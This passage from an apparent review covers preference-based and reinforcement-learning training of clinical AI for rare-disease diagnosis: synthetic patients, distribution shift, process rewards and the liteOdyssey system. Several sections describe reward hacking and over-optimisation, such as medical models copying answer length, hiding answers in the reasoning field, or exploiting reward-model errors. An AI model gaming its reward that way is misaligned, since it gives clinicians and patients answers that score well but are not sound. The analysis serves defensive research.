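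On 821 held-out records, the GRPO model had the best average accuracy, but only by a small margin (77.14%, compared with 76.69% for the supervised model). It was better at choosing the strategy (76.5% against 73.8%), although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It was no better on the type of infertility and slightly worse on the regimen and the dose.

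Two specialists then compared answers to 100 of the cases without knowing where each answer came from. They saw the two models' answers and the plan from the patient's chart, with reasoning that GPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. They picked the supervised model's answer as best in 51.2% of comparisons, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%.

This result depends heavily on one of the two reviewers, who preferred the supervised model to the GRPO model 77.5% of the time, a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.24. The other preferred it only 54% of the time, a gap of 0.16. Pooling their choices gives 66.2%, a gap of 0.67, so a reward model trained on the pooled data would learn a strength of preference that neither reviewer had. Their separate ratings agreed only slightly to moderately, depending on the measure, partly because nearly every answer got a 4 or 5 out of 5. On those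 ratings, the supervised model led by 0.09 points for reasoning and 0.12 for feasibility, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction.

The ratings give some idea of what the specialists valued. They rated the supervised model's plans 4.23 for feasibility when the dose matched the chart exactly and 4.19 when it did not. Getting the regimen or the strategy right made little difference either. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists were judging whether the plan made sense as a whole. The specialists chose the supervised model's answers even though they flagged unsupported statements in them slightly more often (18.5%, compared with 15%).

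Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox" because training raised the measured accuracy and may have lowered the clinical quality. The result may be less paradoxical than it sounds, because GRPO rewarded agreement with the charted plan, which the reviewers picked least often, less than a quarter of the time. Good doctors can choose different regimens for the same patient, so a field scored as wrong may be another reasonable choice. In genetic diagnosis, the name of the disease is more clearly right or wrong, but the choice of the next test is often a matter of judgement.

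The study is also limited because both reviewers co-wrote the paper, all the records came from one hospital, and the task was not genetic diagnosis. More importantly for transfer, GRPO trained the model to match charts, not to please clinicians. The DPO model did learn from pairs of answers, but the specialists never reviewed it. The study is therefore a reason not to rely on correctness alone, but it does not test training on clinicians' preferences.

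Reinforcement learning can also produce answers that clinicians prefer, at least when both the training and test cases are simulated. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared a baseline model with one trained by reinforcement learning in simulated consultations, without knowing which was which. Across 97 cases, they preferred the trained model's management plan 75.3% of the time.

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, which were common in the same comparison. On empathy and tone, the clinicians preferred the trained model in 29.9% of cases and the baseline in 8.2%, and called 62% a tie. The reward gap is 1.29 if developers discard the ties, and 0.44 if they count each tie as half a win for both sides. Geneticists comparing two answers that name the same disease would probably declare many ties, so this choice could determine how strongly training favours the preferred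 answers.

### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

If experts have written down their steps, a program can check those steps as well as the final answer. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*. Their task was deciding whether a gene causes a disease, which comes before the diagnosis of any patient. ClinGen's expert panels do this by reading the literature, sorting the evidence into categories and placing each gene–disease pair in a class. Lee and colleagues used five of these classes, from "definitive" to "no known disease relationship".

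Their system has a supervisor model and six assistants, each looking for one kind of experimental evidence, such as results from animal models. The supervisor reads the abstracts, decides which articles to send to which assistants, and then picks a class. The researchers trained it with GRPO and two kinds of reward.

The outcome reward is 4 points for the right class, 2 for a neighbouring class, and so on down to −4. The process reward uses the F1 score to compare the supervisor's requests with the evidence that the expert panel recorded, which penalises both missed and unnecessary requests. If the panel's record calls for five requests and the supervisor makes four, three of which match, the F1 score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. The researchers cube this score before converting it to a scale from −4 to 4, so 0.67 earns about −1.6 points. The supervisor has to get nearly all requests right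 to earn a positive reward.

The results for the middle-sized of three models were:

| Training | Accuracy of the final class | Evidence F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.195 | 0.417 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.732 | 0.392 |
| Outcome and process rewards | 0.732 | 0.520 |
| Outcome and process rewards, plus fine-tuned assistants | 0.750 | 0.512 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 0.750 and an F1 of 0.520 together, but the detailed results show that they come from different versions of the system. For this model, adding the process reward improved the evidence but did not change the accuracy. Across all models and set-ups, it raised accuracy in four of six cases, mostly by small amounts.

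The second row is the most worrying because, with the outcome reward alone, the system got the class right nearly four times as often as before training, while its evidence got slightly worse. It may have learned which classes the panels use most often, or recognised well-known genes. Every trained version, large or small, scored between 0.70 and 0.80, which is consistent with either explanation. A system trained on synthetic patients and rewarded only for naming the right disease could take similar shortcuts.

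Lee and colleagues used a stricter test than usual: they trained the system on the work of 40 expert panels and tested it on eight others, so it faced new specialties and the judgements of new experts. The result is evidence of transfer between groups of experts who follow the same written procedure and read the same kind of article, but the test included no patients. To save computing time, the researchers gave the supervisor the panel's own findings during training instead of the assistants' reports. In the test, the supervisor had to work with assistants that make mistakes, and the system recovered exactly the right set of evidence in only 29% of cases.

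Parts of a patient's diagnosis could be checked in the same way. The points system for classifying variants is explicit enough for a program to check, if the synthetic patient includes the necessary data. The reward in *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated consultations, gives partial credit for asking the questions a case requires, along with credit for the right diagnosis, tools and actions. For reasoning without a written standard, clinicians could mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and developers could use the marks to train what Lambert calls a process reward model. Marking each step takes the clinician longer than choosing between two whole answers, but it shows where an answer went wrong.

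### Learning from overrides in real care

In a staged comparison, the clinician chooses between two system-written answers, and no patient's care depends on the choice. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using the decisions clinicians make in ordinary work instead. A clinician can accept, modify or reject a system's recommendation, and each override gives a preference pair in which the clinician's own action is preferred to the recommendation. The authors work for Altitude, which has a system in use in chronic care. Their paper sets out a framework and reports no results yet.

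Overrides have several advantages over staged feedback. The clinician can do something the system never suggested, whereas both options in a staged comparison may be poor. A small modification shows that the recommendation was nearly right and what was wrong with it. The clinician also knows the patient and may have information missing from the record. Finally, a real patient, unlike a synthetic one, has a later course that shows, at least roughly, whether the clinician was right.

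The difficulty is to work out why the clinician disagreed. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons, shown here with invented examples from genetics:

| Reason for the override | Example | What should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing context | The geneticist has examined the girl and knows her muscle tone is normal | The patient data the system receives |
| Clinical judgement | She thinks the variant is too weakly supported to report | The reward model |
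| Workflow | She has no time to discuss genome sequencing today | Nothing |
| Local protocol | Her hospital requires a gene panel before a genome | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | A paediatrician has never ordered the test and refers the girl elsewhere | The support that clinician gets |

Of the five kinds of override, only a disagreement of judgement is direct evidence that the recommendation was worse. If developers treat all five alike, the system can learn the wrong lesson. Singh and colleagues imagine a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend. Experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time. Early-career nurse practitioners override it 80% of the time, often because they have never started a patient on the drug. The rate for the whole group is 55%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the internists' choices imply a gap of 1.73 in favour of the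 drug, while the pooled choices imply a gap of 0.20 against it. A system trained on the pooled choices would stop recommending a good treatment, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

As a remedy, the researchers propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the area. The program estimates each clinician's skill from how well the current reward model predicts their decisions, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular, since clinicians count as skilled when they agree with a model that learned from clinicians like them. They therefore propose to check the finished reward model against patients' outcomes and reject it if the actions it scores highly are associated with worse results. That check needs careful causal analysis, because sicker patients get different treatment.

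Some problems would remain. If the skilled clinicians share a mistaken habit, the weighting strengthens it. A clinician who accepts nearly every recommendation appears to approve of them strongly. And once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept it, so the system gets no evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

This would be hard to apply in genetic diagnosis. Singh and colleagues assume 400 to 600 recommendations per clinician per week and outcomes within months. A geneticist sees far fewer patients, each with a different rare disease, and a confirmed diagnosis may take years or never come. Overrides could still help check staged feedback. If geneticists prefer a kind of answer on synthetic patients but regularly reject it in clinic, developers would learn that the preference had not carried over. Feedback can also take other forms, such as the edits to a system's written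 instructions that Nguyen and colleagues collected.

### What a preference adds when the answer is known

A program can check whether the system has named a synthetic patient's disease correctly, which leaves the clinician to judge the rest of the answer. Suppose the patient is a girl with seizures, little speech, fluid in her ears and a variant of uncertain significance in the causal gene. The system writes two answers, both ranking the right disease first. In answer A, it declares the variant to be the cause and recommends telling the family. In answer B, it explains that the evidence for the variant is still weak, asks for samples from both parents, and suggests treating her ears before drawing strong conclusions from her speech. A program that checks only the first-ranked disease gives both answers full marks, so GRPO would reinforce them equally. Most geneticists would presumably prefer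 B for its reasoning, caution and choice of next steps, and their preference would add information that the program's check does not provide.

The choice is harder when the better-reasoned answer names the wrong disease. If the right disease earns 1 point and the developers simply add the reward model's score, a wrong answer that clinicians prefer by three to one for its reasoning gets 1.10 points more from the reward model than the right answer does, and so scores higher overall. Giving the preference less weight helps, but Bradley–Terry gaps have no upper limit, so a strong enough preference could still outweigh correctness. It would be safer to have clinicians compare only answers that the program has marked as equally correct, so that their preference cannot reward a wrong diagnosis over a right one.

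Having clinicians compare two answers that name the same disease would also make it easier to decide whether to tell them the diagnosis. Clinicians who don't know it will sometimes favour a persuasive wrong answer, while those who do may be too generous to reasoning that reached the right disease by luck. Knowing the diagnosis wouldn't favour either answer in such a pair, although hindsight could still make a confident answer look better than it deserved to.

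Clinicians can also say in advance how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) used a table of rewards and penalties that dermatologists had set for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis. Missing a melanoma carried a larger penalty than missing a less dangerous cancer. After reinforcement learning with this table, the model detected 79.5% of melanomas in a separate set of images, up from 61.4%, and its average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. In a test, 89 dermatologists diagnosed 68.0% of images correctly on their own, 75.3% with the original model and 79.9% with the retrained one.

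Using such a table requires a known diagnosis for every case, and synthetic patients have one. Geneticists could decide once that overlooking a treatable epilepsy is much worse than overlooking a disease with no treatment, and a program could apply that decision to thousands of cases. They would have to score groups of diseases, because a full table for 7,000 diseases would have 49 million cells.

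Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to use these judgements, however. Barata and colleagues also asked ten experts how likely a diagnosis would have to be before they acted on it, and applied those thresholds to the original model without retraining it. In a test with several treatment options, the original model mismanaged 21.8% of cancerous and precancerous lesions, the retrained model 13.4%, and the original model with the experts' thresholds 5.2%. All the values came from doctors, and Barata and colleagues suggest that patients should help set them in future. In genetics, parents might well differ from their doctors on how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a treatable disease.

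## Why a preference learned on synthetic cases can fail on real ones

A reward model can predict geneticists' choices on synthetic patients almost perfectly and still push a system in the wrong direction for real ones. This can happen in four ways:

1. Real records look different from synthetic ones, and the reward model is less accurate on them.
2. The mix of diagnoses is different, and many real patients have no diagnosis that anyone can find.
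3. The clinician would choose a different answer if the patient were real.
4. Training finds answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken.

Each needs its own remedy. For example, more varied synthetic patients could help with unfamiliar records, but not with a clinician who would choose differently for a real family. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similar distinctions for reinforcement learning in general. Its experiments, run in a small grid game, separately changed the starting position, the player's view of the grid and the reward.

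### When real records look different

Let e(x) be the amount by which the reward model overrates the system's answer to case x, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Its average error on each type of patient is

error on synthetic patients = sum over x of p_syn(x) × e(x)

error on real patients = sum over x of p_real(x) × e(x)

where p_syn(x) and p_real(x) are the shares of synthetic and real patients with a case like x. In an invented example, the leading variant is clearly pathogenic in 90% of synthetic patients and uncertain in 10%. Among real patients the shares are 30% and 70%. The reward model has mostly seen clear variants, so it overrates confident answers by 0.05 when the variant is clear and by 0.40 when it is uncertain. Its average error is then 0.085 on synthetic patients and 0.295 on real ones. A test on fresh synthetic patients would reveal only the smaller number.

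The standard correction is to weight each synthetic case by p_real(x) / p_syn(x). A case with a clear variant gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and a case with an uncertain variant gets 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weighted average error on synthetic patients is then 0.295, the same as on real ones. Developers can also use the weights when training the reward model, to emphasize the cases that are common in clinic. Weighting adds noise, because a few cases get most of the weight. The average squared weight is 5, so 1,000 reweighted cases are about as informative as 200 ordinary ones.

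Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a general limit on this kind of error. The average reward that a policy appears to earn in use can differ from its true reward by at most

C × √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training data and C is the square root of the average squared weight. C is no larger than the product of two factors, one for the change in cases and one for the change in answers. If the answers have not changed, C in the example is √5, or 2.24, and √L is 0.135. The limit is therefore 0.302, just above the actual error of 0.295.

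Reweighting fails when a real case has no synthetic counterpart, because the weight divides by the case's frequency in the synthetic data, which is zero. Sixteen of the 465 UDN patients had more than one causal gene, but the simulator of Alsentzer and colleagues never produces such a patient, and reweighting the other synthetic patients cannot make up for this. Tang and colleagues assume this situation away, so their limit does not apply to it. Having very few such patients is not much better. If one synthetic patient in 1,000 had more than one causal gene, each would have to count about 34 times to match the UDN proportion, and the reward model would learn about the whole group from a few synthetic cases.

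Nobody knows p_real(x) for a whole patient record either. Developers could estimate the weights with a program that distinguishes synthetic patients from real ones, but the one Alsentzer and colleagues tried relied mostly on terms that appeared almost entirely in one group. Such terms make the weights extreme.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tested reweighting where the weights are easier to get. As training changes a policy, its answers drift from those the reward model learned from. Both the old and the new policy assign a known probability to every answer, so the ratio used for the weights is easy to calculate. The task was to summarise online posts, and a larger reward model stood in for human judges. Standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time. Retraining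 the reward model twice during training, with new weights on the old comparisons, raised this to 73.6%.

That is a good result for a method that needs no new judgements, but the weights may explain only part of it. They were so noisy that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. The researchers also changed the drift penalty to measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a smaller comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting whole patient records would presumably be harder, and developers would have to guess the weights.

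### How reward models do outside their training data

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones in DPO, where the policy serves as its own reward model. They built both kinds from the same six language models and trained them on the same comparisons of mathematical answers. The table gives the share of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

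| Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward model (DPO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection of maths answers | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Maths answers with different surface wording | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| A new subject (chat or code) | 56.3% | 51.7% |

In a simpler experiment, the models learned to score agreement with a statement above disagreement. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, because their rewards depended on particular words. If the synthetic comparisons always use the phrase "variant of uncertain significance" and a hospital writes "class 3 variant", a preference learned through DPO might not carry over. But when training used general chat, the implicit models did as well as the separate ones or better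 on maths and code.

In a similar example from robotics, *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a reward model to judge progress in opening a drawer, then tested it on closing one. The share of pairs the model ranked correctly fell from 93% to 51%, although its rank correlation with the true reward fell less sharply, from 0.82 to 0.47. The training set was small, so a model trained on more data might have carried over better.

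These experiments changed the answers or the task, but none compared synthetic with real preference data. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) did so on a small scale, using conversations between carers and young children. The researchers trained one model with DPO to favour real children's replies and another to favour replies written by a language model. On test pairs from real conversations, the first model scored about 4% higher than before training and the second only about 0.5% higher. The synthetic replies had looked better during training, because the model trained on them separated good replies from bad ones more sharply. Child conversation is far from genetics, but the result shows that a strong training signal on synthetic data can produce very little improvement on real data.

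### When the mix of diagnoses is different

Suppose every synthetic patient has a findable diagnosis and a system names it 60% of the time. Because abstaining is never correct on these cases, the system learns to always name a disease. In a clinic where 35% of patients have a findable diagnosis, it would be right for 21% of all patients (0.35 × 0.60), miss the diagnosis in another 14%, and name a disease for the 65% who have no findable diagnosis. In the exome study described earlier, where 51 of 245 people received a diagnosis, the same system would be right for about one person in eight.

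The system has the same information about each disease in the clinic as it had on synthetic patients, but the disease it names is less likely to be right. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and abstaining scores 0. Always naming a disease then scores an average of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points per synthetic patient, which is better than abstaining, but 0.21 − 0.79 = −0.58 points per real patient, which is worse. A geneticist who favours naming a disease over abstaining on synthetic patients is therefore judging those cases correctly, and a reward model that learns this preference from her is accurate on them, but always naming a disease still does harm in the clinic.

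If a wrong answer loses c points, the system should name a disease only when its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 80% when c is 4. Developers could remove the causal gene from some synthetic patients' lists so that abstaining is sometimes the better answer. They would still need to know roughly how many real patients have no findable diagnosis.

The relative frequency of diseases also matters. The recipe for RaDaR's stories produced 30 feature sets for every disease, however rare. Suppose a child's features are twice as likely under disease B as under disease A. In a set with equal numbers of both, B is the right answer two times out of three. If A is 20 times as common in the clinic, B is right only 2 times in 22, or 9%, so A becomes the better answer for the same record. Weighting each synthetic patient by how common the disease is would correct this,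 provided those frequencies are known.

### When the clinician would judge differently

A geneticist comparing answers about a synthetic patient sees a few lines of text. With a real patient, she also has the full record and has met the family, and a mistake would have consequences. Each of these differences could change which answer she prefers.

Take a girl whose variant is uncertain and whose mother is pregnant again. Answer A tells the parents that the variant is the cause, while answer B waits for their own samples. The geneticist thinks the variant is 80% likely to be the cause. Say that a correct explanation today is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and waiting is worth 0.6 because the answer comes later. Then

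value of A − value of B = (0.8 − 0.2 × c) − 0.6 = 0.2 − 0.2 × c

An error on a synthetic case harms nobody, so c is 0 and A is ahead by 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the geneticist will choose A 55% of the time. For the real family, who may make decisions about the pregnancy, c might be 5, which would put A behind by 0.8, and she would choose it only 31% of the time. A conscientious clinician will try to imagine the harm when she judges a synthetic case, but she may give it less weight than she would for a real family.

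More comparisons on synthetic patients would only increase the reward model's confidence that A is better. Reweighting would not help either, because it assumes that the mix of cases changes while the right output for any given case stays the same, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states. Here the preferred answer has changed for the same case. Developers could add more of the missing context to the synthetic case, such as the pregnancy, or ask clinicians to state separately how serious each error would be, as the dermatologists did for skin cancer.

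No one appears to have published an experiment in which the same clinicians judged the same answers for matched synthetic and real patients, so the size of this effect is unknown. The overrides that Singh and colleagues propose to collect would at least record choices clinicians make in real care, though not always for clinical reasons.

### When training exploits the reward model's mistakes

The problem is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where a system writes n answers to a case and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If each answer has a chance p of being right and the selection is perfect, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

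1 − (1 − p)^n

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which p = 0.3 and n = 10 yield 97%. But a real reward model makes mistakes, and a larger n also increases the chance of encountering one.

Some mistakes could come from the absent features that Alsentzer and colleagues' simulator adds as evidence against look-alike diseases. Answers that use these absences to dismiss a rival disease will tend to win comparisons, so the reward model may learn to score such arguments highly. In a real record, however, a feature may go unmentioned because nobody looked for it.

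Suppose that 30% of a system's answers to a real case are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% use this argument to dismiss the true disease. The reward model gives the last kind the highest score of all. Otherwise it picks a right answer whenever there is one. The chance of a right answer is then 0.99^n − 0.69^n:

| Answers per case (n) | Right answer picked | Flawed argument picked | Drift from the original system |
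| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 3.6 |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 5.2 |

The last column uses the conventional formula for the drift that best-of-n causes, log n − (n − 1)/n. The average score of the chosen answers rises steadily down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning can also cause it, because it makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not their scores are accurate.

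This rise and fall is a common finding, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) seeks a remedy for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the useful limit at roughly 64 to 256 answers. But the decline may not happen in every case. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), accuracy can keep improving if right answers dominate among the very highest scores. In the invented example, the flawed answers dominate there instead.

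More comparisons improve a reward model, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. Each small model then picked from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest true reward it reached for any number of answers. That peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that grows by only 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels. Geneticists with little time therefore have reason to consider which comparisons they make as well as how many.

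Medical systems have exploited rewards in fairly crude ways. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images. To save expert time, developers often treat a reference answer as the preferred one. Reference answers tend to be short, and in this study direct preference optimization (DPO) taught the model to copy their length. It got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy didn't improve.

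Checking answers against a known diagnosis does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes models trained to reason about a medical question before choosing from a list of answers. Some put the answer in the space meant for reasoning, and others ignored the required format. Tarek and Beheshti penalize both behaviors in the reward, but this works only for behaviors that developers have already noticed.

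Simulators can leave subtle traces in the text they generate. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) studied programs that imitate people talking to a chatbot. Even when a pair of these programs had the same goals and talked to the same chatbot, a classifier could tell their conversations apart 63% to 92% of the time. A reward model could detect similar traces in synthetic patients, even though geneticists reading the cases might never notice them.

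The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one defence, which is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree about it. This is less useful against simulator traces, because reward models trained on the same synthetic patients are likely to make the same mistake. A more direct defence is to collect new judgements on the system's latest answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

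### Why the preference might still carry over

Many preferences about reasoning may depend little on the details of the case. A geneticist who likes an answer because it asks for the parents' samples before blaming an uncertain variant would probably like it for almost any disease. If the reward model has learned that reason, the tidier symptoms of synthetic patients matter little. *GIFT* (2026) applies this idea in robotics by tying rewards to a person's underlying intent. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to a new domain using examples that nobody has judged. In genetics, that could mean combining judged synthetic cases with unjudged real records.

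This argument assumes that clinicians would have the same reasons in front of a real patient, and that the reward model has learned those reasons rather than something that merely accompanies them in the simulator. The results of Razin and colleagues partly support it. Their separate reward models performed well on new wording but did little better than guessing on a new subject. It is hard to know whether a real patient record is more like new wording or a new subject.

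The drift penalty is another reason for hope because it limits how far a faulty reward can move the system. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training with penalty τ can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^(1/τ). With τ at 0.5, a flawed argument that the original system used 1% of the time can rise to at most about 7%. With τ at 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too large to offer any protection.

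The right amount of drift depends on how well the comparisons carry over from one case to another. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on the true gain from training:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the spread in quality among answers, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given case, used as a rough measure of how well preferences generalise. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 0.1, drift beyond about 7.6 cannot raise the ceiling. With p at 0.001, that limit falls to about 3.0. In best-of-n terms, these limits correspond to choosing from about 5,400 answers and about 50 answers respectively. If preferences on synthetic patients carry over poorly, developers should therefore permit less drift during training.

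The protection depends on the original system being reasonably safe on real patients and on rewards having an upper limit, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no such limit. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* cites earlier work in which a drift penalty could not eliminate reward errors when very large errors were common enough. Developers also usually measure drift on the training cases. If those are all synthetic, a system could stay close to its original behaviour on them and still change a great deal on real records.

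Finally, a sufficiently varied simulator might cover most of what occurs in real patients. In the first example, if the developers raise the share of synthetic patients with an uncertain variant from 10% to 35%, the largest weight falls from 7 to 2, and 1,000 reweighted cases carry as much information as about 650 ordinary ones instead of 200. The share doesn't have to match the clinic's exactly for this to help. The analysis by Tang and colleagues also favours variety when estimating how well a system performs. For a fixed total number of answers, their limit on sampling error is tightest with one answer to each of many cases, rather than many answers to a few.

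Varied synthetic cases help only if they include the kinds of case that occur in clinic, and a simulator's designers can vary only what they have thought of. Learning from real examples could fill some gaps. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trained a simulated chatbot user to fool a program that tried to tell it from real people. When the program was trained only once, the simulator learned to exploit its mistakes and became easier to tell from real users. Repeatedly retraining the program on new simulated conversations narrowed the gap between simulated and real users. The method needs many real conversations for comparison, and most rare diseases have no equivalent supply of patient records.

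## What happened when clinician feedback was taken to real patients

The closest test so far used no synthetic patients. In *Teaching agentic AI to learn expert reasoning for rare disease diagnosis*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) describe liteOdyssey, a system they first reported in June 2026. Clinicians gave feedback mainly on published cases, and the researchers then tested the system on real patients from the UDN. It did far better than an unaided language model on published cases but only slightly better on UDN patients.

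### How the feedback changed the system

liteOdyssey consists of an off-the-shelf language model, a long set of written instructions, and tools for searching public databases. The model's weights never change. The clinicians' feedback changes the instructions, through a loop that Nguyen and colleagues call Policy Iteration with Human Feedback (PIHF):

1. The model works through 50 development cases under the current instructions.
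2. A second model criticises the reasoning, using a marking scheme that experts wrote, and tries to trace each failure to an instruction. Typical failures are settling on an early candidate too soon or ruling out a disease for a bad reason.
3. The model proposes a change of wording for failures that recur.
4. A clinician accepts the change if it reflects sound reasoning, and rejects it if it merely suits the test cases.
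5. The model reruns all 50 cases, and the change stays only if the results are no worse.

The researchers started from an expert's own workflow, written out as instructions. Development took 42 iterations, 17 of which changed the configuration. The researchers froze the instructions once performance levelled off.

PIHF takes its name from policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Large Language Models can Implement Policy Iteration* (2022) had already applied this method to a model's prompt instead of its weights, without expert demonstrations. PIHF adds a clinician who decides which changes to keep. In weight-based preference training, each choice changes the weights slightly. In PIHF, a single decision can affect every later case, so a few decisions can make a large difference, but a mistake can also cause widespread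 damage. Clinicians can at least read the instructions and find the mistake.

The rerun in step 5 is a fairly weak safeguard. If a new rule harms one patient in 20, a rerun of 50 randomly chosen cases has a 92% chance of revealing the harm in at least one of them. If the rule harms one in 100, the chance is only about 40%. The rerun also cannot reveal harm to types of patients missing from the 50 cases.

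A companion paper, *From Answers to Policies* (2026), describes the method more formally. It defines the system as its instructions and tools. People first decide which parts may change, how to score them, which test data to protect and when to stop. An admission rule then compares the evidence for the current and proposed versions, which may lead to adopting the new version, keeping the old one, revising further or rolling back. The experiments use three general reasoning benchmarks, including one in mathematics, so they provide no evidence about patients.

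### What the final instructions contain

Nguyen and colleagues reproduce the instructions for the published cases in full. The model makes an initial assessment of the patient, then looks up genes that match the recorded features. Each HPO term has a weight inversely proportional to the number of genes linked to it. A term linked to three genes has a weight of 1/3, while "seizure", linked to more than 400, has a weight below 1/400.

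The model next checks how well established each gene's link to disease is, reads the disease descriptions and rates its own confidence. If confidence is low, it searches again. It must explicitly compare its top two candidates before answering. In one case of Myhre syndrome, the unaided model proposed better-known bone diseases and missed the correct diagnosis. With the tools and instructions, the model found that the causal gene, *SMAD4*, matched 11 of the patient's features, and ranked the syndrome first.

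Some of the rules guard against problems described in the previous section. The model must not reject a disease solely because a feature is absent. If a patient has three or fewer features and all are very common, the model must report low confidence. A girl with only seizures, late walking and little speech might well fall under this rule. The model may then report that the features are too nonspecific for a confident diagnosis, but it must still list five diseases.

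Other rules may suit a benchmark better than a clinic. One is that the model has to rank diseases within a family of similar ones by how well each fits the patient, not by how common it is. That works if most diseases in the test appear only a few times, but less well in a clinic, where some diseases are much more common than others. For example, in a case of Muenke syndrome, in which seams of the skull close too early, the unaided model ranked the syndrome first, but liteOdyssey worked through rarer causes and dropped it from the top five.

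### Results on published cases

The researchers tested liteOdyssey, which runs on GPT-5.4, on 1,243 published cases covering 722 diseases. Of these cases, 370 came from the LIRICAL collection and 873 from the Phenopacket Store. They compared it with GPT-5.4 given the same features but no tools or special instructions. A language model judged whether each answer matched the known diagnosis. Recall@1 was 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone and 59.3% for liteOdyssey, a gain of 32.8 points.

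Only 50 of these cases, all from LIRICAL, had been used in development, and 679 of the 722 diseases did not appear in those 50. On the other 320 LIRICAL cases, Recall@1 rose 23.4 percentage points, from 34.1% to 57.5%. The gain on the 50 development cases was about 24 points, calculated by subtracting the other 320 from the full LIRICAL results. The gains were similar, so there is little sign that 42 iterations on the same cases overfitted the instructions to them.

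The instructions also worked with other models. On the Phenopacket Store, a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, reached 57.2% with the same instructions and tools, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. liteOdyssey rarely got a case wrong that the unaided model got right (1.4% to 2.4% of cases). Nguyen and colleagues count 85 such cases, presumably across several models. In 70 of them, liteOdyssey had reported low or moderate confidence, which would give a clinician some warning.

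The largest gain came in 150 cases whose disease the researchers could not match to an Orphanet entry, where Recall@1 rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. Nguyen and colleagues treat these cases as a stand-in for newly described or poorly indexed diseases, and suggest that liteOdyssey can find diagnoses the model does not readily recall.

A less encouraging possibility is that the model would do worse on real patients whose cases haven't been published. It can search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for unusual combinations of features, and for a published case, that search could return the report the case came from. The disease catalogues may also have taken their feature lists from that report, especially if few other patients with the disease have been described.

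### How much came from the tools

The researchers added the parts of the system one layer at a time to find out which ones mattered. A second AI model wrote the improved prompt in the second row of the table, with no human help. All versions used GPT-5.4, and an answer counted only if it gave the exact OMIM number of the disease.

| Version (Recall@1) | LIRICAL, 370 cases | Phenopacket Store, 150 cases without an Orphanet match | Phenopacket Store, 573 further cases |
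| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| With an improved prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| With access to the databases as well | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Full liteOdyssey | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

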